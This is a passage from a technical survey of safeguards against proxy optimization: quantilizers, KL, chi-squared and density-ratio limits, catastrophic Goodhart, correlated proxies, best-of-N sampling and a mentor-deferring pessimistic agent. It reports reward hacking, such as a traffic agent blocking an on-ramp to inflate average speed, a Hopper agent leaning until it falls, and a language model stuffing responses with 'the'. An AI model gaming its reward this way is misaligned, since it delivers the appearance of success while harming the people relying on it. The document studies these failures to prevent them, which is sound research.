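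If 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968, and at least 316 states pass it. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking a corrupt state, so its average true reward is at least 0.94. With 1,000 corrupt states, this guaranteed average drops to 0.47.

The bound is weak when high rewards are scarce. If only ten states pass the threshold and ten may be corrupt, it guarantees nothing. It also weakens when the agent cannot stay in one place. Everitt and colleagues point out that sampling among high-reward policies does not solve this, since many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general agent instead looks for policies that draw reward from separate sets of states and favours those with larger sets. The formula is the same, but δ must now account for travel time. An agent that spends nine tenths of its time between rewarding states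 can have a δ of at most 0.1, so its guarantee is also below 0.1. They say this version needs too much data and computation for practical use.

They tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles gave 0.1. With four goals and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 over a hundred runs, while Q-learning, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, averaged less than 0.01. With one goal, the quantilising agent got only 0.05. This seems inconsistent with the definition, because only the goal and the corrupt tile pass the threshold, and an agent that chose evenly between them would average about 0.45. The same two tiles pass at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, yet the agent scored 0.38 and 0.13. The program they tested apparently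 did not sample evenly, so the one-goal results are poor evidence about the agent in the theorem.

Another weakness of the theorem as protection against harm is that it limits only long-run average reward, and the agent visits every state before it starts to choose. A robot that did this would need some other safeguard while it explores. The proof assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible disasters. The theorem also treats corruption as fixed and leaves open what happens if the agent's own actions can corrupt the reward.

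### Plans whose steps are harmless one by one

The three routes differ in what they assume about how harm accumulates. Quantilizing over whole policies requires no such assumption. For the trading program, cornering the market is then a single course of action with a very low base probability, and the cap applies to it directly.

Quantilal control assumes that harm is a sum of costs attached to states. If the state records only the day's trade, every purchase looks the same, so no cost function can make the tenth purchase worse than the first. The theorem still holds for the costs it covers, but these don't include the harm of cornering the market. If the state also records how many units the program holds, a cost function can attach the harm to holding ten. The base policy reaches that state once in ten billion attempts, so the agent would incur an enormous penalty for reaching it regularly.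 The designer therefore needs to know that holdings might matter, even without knowing that cornering the market is harmful.

A designer could put the whole history into the state so that the cost could depend on anything that happened. The largest ratio would then again be the ratio for a complete trajectory, so the agent would face the same limits as one that quantilizes over whole policies. The computation would also become impractical, because its running time is polynomial in the number of states, which would now grow exponentially with the number of days. With four possible actions a day, there are more than a million histories after ten days.

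The corrupted-reward agent assumes that the observed reward is wrong in only a few states and that each state's true reward is fixed. It therefore has the same weakness: if the reward for each purchase is correct when the purchase is considered alone, no state is corrupt, and m can be zero while the program corners the market. Recording the holdings in the state helps only if the designer also counts the dangerous levels correctly. If control of the market begins at six units instead of ten, the five states with six to ten units are all corrupt, including some the designer might have thought safe. In a problem with eleven possible holdings, the guarantee then falls to about 0.11.

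## Distance penalties when the base policy is trusted

Many AI systems limit their average distance from a base policy but do not cap the density ratio of individual actions. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model's score is the proxy utility, and the starting model is the base policy.

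If people trust the base policy itself, errors in learning it are not a concern, and the protection depends on which measure of distance from that policy the designer limits.

### One catastrophe under three limits

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = e^−10 has its cut-off exactly between two actions, so every action it takes has a density ratio of e^10, or about 22,026, relative to the base policy. Its KL divergence from the base policy is therefore 10 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 22,025. Each of these three numbers alone gives a different upper bound on the probability of the catastrophe under the quantilizer.

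The density ratio gives the tightest limit. The catastrophe can be at most 22,026 times as likely as under the base policy, so its probability is at most about 2.2%.

For chi-squared, let p be the base probability of the catastrophe and x the agent's. The difference x − p is the average, under the base, of a product of two factors: the density ratio minus one, and an indicator (1 if the catastrophe happens, 0 otherwise) minus p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. These average squares are χ² and p(1 − p), so

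x ≤ p + √(χ²·p(1 − p)) ≈ √(22,025 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.148,

or about 15%.

For KL, we can ignore everything about an action except whether it causes the catastrophe. Grouping actions in this way never increases KL, so

x·ln(x/p) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ 10.

The left side grows as x rises above p, so x is largest when the two sides are equal. At x = 0.763, the first term is about 10.34 and the second is about −0.34. The KL constraint alone therefore allows the catastrophe about 76% of the time.

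| Known limit | Highest chance of catastrophe | Limit needed to guarantee 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 22,026 | 2.2% | 22,026 |
| Chi-squared of 22,025 | 15% | 485 |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 0.2 nats |

The quantilizer stays under 2.2%. The higher figures apply to other agents at the same distance, some of which reach them by forcing the catastrophe part of the time and otherwise copying the base. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that forcing an outcome with a small probability α adds only about α·ln(α/p) nats of KL divergence. An optimizer also has a reason to do this if the catastrophe scores 1 on the proxy and everything else scores 0. The best policy within 10 nats of the base then causes the catastrophe 76% of the time.

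A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β doesn't set a fixed limit on the policy's divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximizes expected proxy utility minus β times KL multiplies each action's base probability by e^(U/β), where U is the action's proxy utility, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a million and scores Δ more than everything else. Its probability under the new policy is about 2.2% if Δ is 10β, 55% if Δ is 14β and 99.8% if Δ is 20β. To choose a β that keeps this probability low, a designer has to know how much the proxy can overrate a catastrophe.

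### Total variation

The quantilizer's total variation distance from the base is 1 − q, or about 0.99995, and that distance alone barely limits the probability of the catastrophe. A small total variation budget limits it to at most the budget plus the base probability. But an agent that maximizes the proxy will shift as much probability as the budget allows to whatever the proxy ranks highest.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes expected proxy utility while keeping its total variation distance from the base under some limit, any action it takes with a higher probability than the base does must be optimal for the proxy. Suppose instead that the agent had raised the probability of a suboptimal action. It could earn more proxy utility by moving a little of that probability to an optimal action. Lowering the probability of the suboptimal action would reduce the distance from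 the base by at least as much as raising the other could increase it, so the agent would still meet the limit. This contradicts the assumption that it was already maximizing expected proxy utility.

At the help desk, an agent with a total variation budget of 0.05 moves 0.05 of probability from answering tickets in order, the lowest-scoring action, to closing tickets unread. The probability of closing tickets unread rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and the expected cost rises from 3.25 to 13.25. If the base never closed tickets unread, the agent would still do so 5% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about the quality of the base, so it applies even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues consider KL the better choice for safety, because a finite KL at least rules out anything the base never does.

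### Heavy-tailed errors

When costs or rewards can be arbitrarily large, unlike the all-or-nothing catastrophe above, the protection from a distance limit also depends on how quickly extreme values become rare under the base policy. A density-ratio cap requires only a finite average cost under the base. A chi-squared limit also requires a finite variance under the base, since the same Cauchy–Schwarz step gives cost(P) ≤ cost(D) + √(χ²·Var(c)). A KL limit requires extreme costs to become rare at least exponentially fast.

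A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are an example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

The proof constructs a policy that makes very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy, so its average is 1.5. A policy that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred has an average reward of about 16.5 and a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 gives the same average reward with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the policy's chance of exceeding the threshold shrinks slightly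 more slowly than the threshold grows, the average reward grows without limit while the KL still goes to zero.

The construction also works for language models. The policy raises the probability of every text that scores above the threshold by one factor and lowers the probability of all other texts by another. The KL divergence between the new and base distributions over texts then equals the KL divergence between their distributions over rewards, and a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the new distribution over texts.

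The proxy is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error. If X makes U heavy-tailed but V is light-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL close to zero. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the possible gain in a light-tailed V shrinks to zero as KL does, so true utility ends up no higher than the base policy's, however high the proxy reward is. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

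The result is worse for harm if the hidden cost is heavy-tailed, because the same construction then gives a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and arbitrarily high expected cost. A cap on the density ratio prevents this. In the numerical example, the ratio is 10 million for the first policy and 10 trillion for the second.

### When errors have light tails

With an exponential tail, a policy can no longer raise its average reward much by making extreme rewards slightly more likely while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy small. If the reward under the base policy exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to one in a hundred requires a divergence of about 10 nats and increases the average from 1 to about 11. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 gives about the same average and also requires about 10 nats.

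Kwa and colleagues state a stronger result for errors that are independent of true utility. If both have light tails and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without bound as the designer relaxes the KL penalty. The last step of their printed proof assumes this conclusion, but a direct argument works when the tails are thin enough for an optimal policy to exist. Write the proxy U as the sum of true utility V and error X. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy shifts V upwards just as it would if there were no error. For example, if V and X are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1, a KL budget of 10 nats raises the expected proxy by 10, of which 8 is true utility.

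This result depends heavily on the error being independent of utility. In one counterexample, utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, yet nearly all the highest proxy scores come from responses of middling quality. Kwa and colleagues say that selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility to 0. The limit is actually 1, but utility stops improving either way. They think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true performance eventually fell as models optimized a reward model harder, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

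Heavy-tailed errors also make quantilizers less useful. Selecting responses that score above a threshold is quantilizing with q equal to the base policy's probability of passing the threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings expected utility back to the base policy's average. Lowering q therefore weakens the protection and, past some point, also reduces the benefit.

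### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

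Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also ran a gradient-based search for texts that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

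They then created the failure deliberately. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", adjusting the penalty to keep KL near 0.5 nats. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the model's responses filled up with "the". They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. But clipping can introduce other errors where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

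The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the base policy, but training need not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which may still raise true utility. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once the proxy reward is large, an agent can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by making them more frequent, and it can stay within the budget by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

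### Proxies that correlate with true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

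In one traffic simulation, the true reward depends on commute times and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when cars behave like human drivers. An agent that maximizes average speed parks a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic never slows down for merging cars, while the cars behind the parked one wait forever.

Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit distributions, which record the share of time each policy spends in each state taking each action. Provided the policy never does anything the base never does, its gain in true reward, in standard deviations of true reward, is at least

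(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

The proof uses the same inequality as the 15% figure. With both rewards standardized, the proxy minus r times the true reward has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of this difference under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from true reward.

For a given χ², a policy's proxy gain is at most √χ². The bound is positive only if the gain exceeds 60% of that maximum when r is 0.8, or 95% when r is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy would improve both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In those cases, maximizing the bound still prevents reward hacking, because the base policy has a bound of zero.

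A highly correlated proxy can still leave out a disaster. Suppose the proxy captures everything except a one-in-a-million catastrophe that is 100 standard deviations bad and unrelated to the proxy under the base policy. The correlation is still 0.995. At a chi-squared of 22,025, the theorem allows a loss of about 15 standard deviations from this omission, which is the earlier 15% chance multiplied by 100.

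### Visits and actions

RLHF penalties compare the probabilities of actions, whereas the theorem compares visits. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, but they can differ in longer tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences including KL and chi-squared, a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward, whatever its scale. In their counterexample, the base policy leaves a good state with a small probability at each step and never returns. If the agent doubles that probability from 1% to 2%, with a discount of 0.99 per step, the KL in that state is 0.004 nats per step, but the agent spends a third less of its time there.

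The experiments covered five environments, with five policies trained for each type and strength of penalty. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength, and higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
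| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base. Penalizing visits helped most with insulin dosing, where the KL penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than the base. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. In the pandemic simulator, KL on visits to states alone gave the best result of any penalty (−10.24). For the language model, the medians differed only slightly, but when another model compared the responses with the base's, one of the five KL-trained models won only 12% of the time, while all five chi-squared models won at least 52%.

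The researchers chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer would not have. In the traffic simulation, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The strength recommended in the theorem depends on r, which is itself a correlation with the unknown reward. A designer can estimate r if the proxy is a learned reward model with a known prediction error on the base's behaviour. A mean squared error of at most 20% of the true reward's variance guarantees an r of at least 0.8.

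### The worst reward consistent with the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the lower bound with an exact worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base, and train the policy against the least favourable one. In the same units as before, its gain under that reward is

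r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, this guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. But both formulas reach zero at the same proxy gain, √((1 − r²)·χ²), so both guarantee improvement over the base for the same policies.

In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states and actions that the base never reaches, where neither formula applies, because of how χ² is estimated. Both methods use a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, since the ratio of visits can't be computed directly in a large environment. According to Liu and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues updated this network too little to make it accurate,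 and training it longer considerably reduced the unwanted visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also clipped the network's output and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ², which made training stable but can hide the large ratios that the penalty is supposed to catch.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound covers only the average error under the base distribution, so the estimate can be badly wrong for an action that the base policy takes one time in a million.

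## Quantilizing and best-of-N sampling from a learned model

When developers have only records of the trusted policy T, they can fit a model D to those records and quantilize the model instead. The quantilizer's theorem still holds, but the bound is now 1/q times the expected harm of D, which includes any harm the fitting errors introduce.

### How fitting errors pass through a quantilizer

Suppose costs lie between 0 and some maximum M, and let e be the total variation distance between T and D. The following derivation is elementary and does not come from a paper. Going from T to D moves at most e of probability from some actions to others, and this can raise the expected cost by at most e·M. The expected cost of D is therefore at most cost(T) + e·M, and the quantilizer's theorem gives

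cost(Q) ≤ (cost(T) + e·M)/q.

The table shows the effect for a trusted policy with an expected cost of one millionth of the maximum.

| q | Bound with a perfect copy of T | Bound with e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% of M | 0.1% of M |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 100% |

At q = 0.01, a fitting error of one part in a thousand raises the bound from 0.01% to about 10% of the maximum. Nearly all of the larger bound comes from the error term, so a safer trusted policy would barely lower it.

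An agent can come very close to this bound. Suppose D gives a probability of 0.001 to a disastrous action that T never takes, and the proxy utility ranks that action first. A 0.01-quantilizer takes it 10% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer always takes it. The bound guarantees nothing once q is as small as e. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same danger without the formula, saying that accepting more risk seems to improve a quantilizer's performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly.

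The damage is this large only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-ranked actions. If they were independent of the proxy, only about a fraction q of them would fall in the top q, and dividing by q would bring their total back to e. They would add about 0.1% of the maximum to the expected cost, whatever the value of q. But there is reason to expect concentration, because people rarely take extreme actions. The records therefore contain few examples of them, and a model that assigns a little probability to unusual behaviour gives the quantilizer extreme actions to select.

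An error of 0.001 is also hard to achieve for long outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the errors can add up. For a response of a thousand tokens, the average error per token has to be about one in a million to guarantee a total of 0.001. Pinsker's inequality gives the same guarantee only if KL(T‖D) is at most 0.000002 nats for the whole response. Developers can't calculate this KL from the training loss, because the loss also includes the entropy of the trusted policy T, which they don't know. They can therefore tell which of two models predicts better, but not how far the better one still is from T.

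### The condition that would preserve the theorem

The original form of the bound still holds if the learned model never makes any action much more likely than the trusted policy does. If D(a) ≤ B·T(a) for every action, then cost(D) ≤ B·cost(T), and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most B·cost(T)/q. With B = 2 and q = 0.01, the bound in the example is 0.02% of the maximum cost instead of 10%. This bound also holds when costs have no maximum.

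Minimizing prediction loss does not guarantee such a cap, because the loss barely penalizes D for putting a little probability on actions that T never takes, and no finite B is large enough for those actions. The cap is also hard to verify from records. To confirm that D has at most doubled the probability of a one-in-a-million action, developers would have to see T take it several times, which requires millions of records.

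Training on prediction controls the opposite ratio, T(a)/D(a), better. *The Coverage Principle* (Block et al., 2025) studies coverage, which measures how much probability a model places on high-quality responses. It finds that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage generalizes faster than the prediction loss. It also shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N methods to succeed. This helps explain why selecting from a learned model is useful, but a model can cover everything a careful person would do and still assign probability to disastrous actions that person would not take.

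### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers that learn from recorded human play. In each of his three tasks, an agent that maximizes the proxy utility can do badly on the true objective.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy utility | True performance | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | −1 per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
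| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

Carey trained the quantilizers by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. The quantilizers learned from only the top fraction q of the episodes, while a plain imitator learned from all of them. The optimizers were standard reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy.

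The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimizers in all three tasks. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than the plain imitator, so their advantage over the optimizers there doesn't show that selecting high-scoring episodes helped. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation, and quantilizers with a larger q gained little. The methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, which doesn't include 0.01.

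Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball gets a useful guarantee for quantilizers from Carey's theorem, because the part missing from its proxy is purely a loss. From the theorem, one would have expected quantilizers to do best there, but they did best in Hopper. People who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to perform better, so the top 1% of episodes were better examples to imitate.

Carey notes that the theorem did not strictly apply, because the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer that the theorem describes. The approximation may have been very poor in Video Pinball, where lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy utility. One per cent of 380 games is about four games, which is very little data for a network that has to play from screen images.

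The Hopper agents also departed from the theorem by averaging actions instead of sampling them. For each joint, the network predicted the probabilities of pushing forward, pushing backward and doing nothing, and the agent applied the average push. If players pushed forward half the time and backward the other half, the agent would not push at all. It could therefore take an action no player ever took, which would make its density ratio unbounded.

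Carey selects the best episodes before training on them, which has the advantage that the network's fitting error is not divided by q. If the trained policy is within e′ of the exact quantilizer in total variation, its expected cost is at most cost(T)/q + e′·M. However, e′ comes from training on only a fraction q of the data. Suppose errors shrink with the square root of the number of demonstrations and both fitting problems are otherwise equally hard. At q = 0.01, selecting first makes the fitting error about 10 times as large as it would be with all the data, whereas fitting first and quantilizing afterwards can multiply the error's effect by 100.

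### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models commonly use best-of-N sampling, which closely resembles quantilizing. The model generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but it can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed.

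Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response. Let F be the probability that one sample from the model scores no higher than response y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

F^N − (F⁻)^N.

The probability that best-of-N sampling returns an output y is the chance that all N samples score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower. This is at most N times the model's probability of writing y, the same cap as for a maximizer that chooses from a random list of N entries. Best-of-N therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

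Best-of-N selects less sharply than a 1/N-quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1% of responses, while best-of-100 misses the top 1% about 37% of the time. In the help-desk example, best-of-10 closes 44.7 tickets at an expected cost of 23.2, while the 0.1-quantilizer closes 46 at an expected cost of 24.5. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that best-of-N cannot achieve more proxy utility than the quantilizer with the same cap. However, best-of-N is more practical in that it needs only N samples and their scores, with no estimate of where the top fraction begins.

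Researchers often describe best-of-N by its KL divergence from the original model, using the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which earlier papers had claimed was exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the N samples.

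As with quantilizers, the KL bound limits rare disasters much less than the cap does. Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats. That bound alone would allow a one-in-a-million catastrophe to happen up to 31% of the time, while the cap limits it to 0.01%.

However, both limits apply to the distance from the learned model, not from the trusted distribution T. If the model's distribution over whole responses is within e of T, the expected cost of best-of-N is at most N·(cost(T) + e·M), where M is the maximum cost. With N = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is again about 10% of M.

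### When more samples make responses worse

Best-of-N also depends on a second learned model, the one that scores the responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what happens when that model is accurate on typical responses but can be wrong about rare ones. Let ε² be its mean squared error on responses from the base model, and let R be the highest possible true reward. They compare best-of-N with a better policy, and write C for one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the base. Once N is large enough relative to C, the regret against the better policy is at most a constant times

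R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + ε·√N.

A larger N lowers the first term because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, but it raises the second because the sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. The density-ratio inequality explains the second term. If we treat the reward model's squared error as the cost, its average under best-of-N is at most N·ε², so the average error is at most ε·√N. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for N = 100. For N = 10,000 it is 1, which is already the largest possible error.

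Suppose that one response in 10,000 gets the highest score but is worthless, and that the reward model is right about everything else. The reward model's ε is then about 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, regret as large as the second term can occur, so a better proof could not remove that term.

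Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses a chi-squared penalty. It aims to give each response its base probability multiplied by (r − λ)/β, where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Responses that score below λ get zero, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to one. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely, however many samples the algorithm draws. A KL penalty with the same β can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely. With the best β, the chi-squared method's regret is within a constant factor of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee from the same information. But the best β depends on C and ε, which designers may not know.

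Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the model without selection.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
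| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Selecting from thousands of samples lowered accuracy with the weakest reward model and raised it with the other three. The comparison favours the chi-squared method because the researchers used its best penalty strength but did not tune N. Even so, many of the differences across their three benchmarks were not statistically significant. On a harder set of maths problems, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 3.3% even with the weakest reward model.

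Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that in practice a well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the chi-squared method or matched it with fewer samples. They explain this by measuring success by the win rate, the probability that the chosen response is truly better than a random response from the base model, with ties counting as half. If the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical responses correctly, best-of-N with the right N achieves the best possible win rate. Best-of-N can still hack the reward when N is too large, so they propose a variant whose guarantee does not get worse with N.

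A guarantee on the win rate does not limit harm. A system that gives a better answer 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% has a win rate of 99%. Sriraman and Block show that a low error in ranking pairs does not ensure low regret in expected reward.

### Choosing N in advance

Developers could look for the N at which true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem under which expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. This would make the search easy, because a designer with true scores for a sample of responses could find the turning point and stop there.

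As printed, the theorem covers every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of the proxy ranking, 1 from the 50th to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The expected true reward rises from 0.49 with one sample to 0.93 with six, falls to about 0.05 with 450, and approaches 1 with 100,000. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for ordinary quality, but the designer would have to know that it also holds for the rarest and highest-scoring responses.

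In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except at the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, best-of-N began to perform noticeably worse at around 50 samples. They also tested a softer rule that draws N responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. From around 50 samples on, it gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. Like best-of-N, it keeps every density ratio at or below N.

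They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which served as the true reward. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement among human raters. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward peaked and then fell, tuning N or the softness of the choice avoided the fall. When selecting by the proxy always lowered the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

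This kind of tuning can find a peak in average quality, but it can easily miss a rare disaster. If the model writes a disastrous response one time in a million, a set of 12,600 responses has only about a 1% chance of containing one.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the selection rule for each prompt according to how the proxy scores are distributed near their maximum. Their method behaves much like best-of-N when very high scores are rare, and selects more cautiously when many responses score near the maximum. They report better results than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. However, the method sets its level of caution from the proxy scores alone, and two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores even when only one of them is right about the top responses.

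### Measuring the learned model's harm directly

Developers don't need to know how closely D matches T if they measure the harm of D itself, because the bound N·cost(D) is useful whenever cost(D) is known to be small. For this bound to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 0.1% with best-of-100 sampling, the chance that a single response from D is catastrophic has to be below one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 sampled responses without a catastrophe, and someone has to check all of them.

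*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling draws unsafe outputs from models that seem safe, but that estimating their probability this way is computationally infeasible at scale. The paper instead uses importance sampling, in which researchers sample from a second model that produces harmful outputs more often, and weight each harmful output by how likely the original model is to produce it. This takes far fewer samples, but the estimate leaves out any kind of harm that the original model can produce and the second model never does.

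The result also varies from prompt to prompt, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. The paper uses test-set results and extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries. Even an accurate estimate covers only the harms evaluators recognize, whereas the original theorem also covered harms nobody had thought of, because the trusted policy already avoided them.

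## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

An agent can avoid the fitting errors of a learned base if the trusted person can make some of its decisions while it works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent and bounds the probability that it causes a disaster that has never happened before.

In a simple setting, a designer could restrict the agent to actions it has seen a person take in the same situation. But in a complex environment, the same situation hardly ever recurs, and an action that was safe before may now be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the environment depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards. They don't assume that it ever restarts or that the agent can undo a mistake.

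### Planning for the worst plausible world

A world-model is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history so far and the latest action. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models and a prior weight for each. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to the observation and reward it just received, then rescales the weights to sum to one to get the posterior weights.

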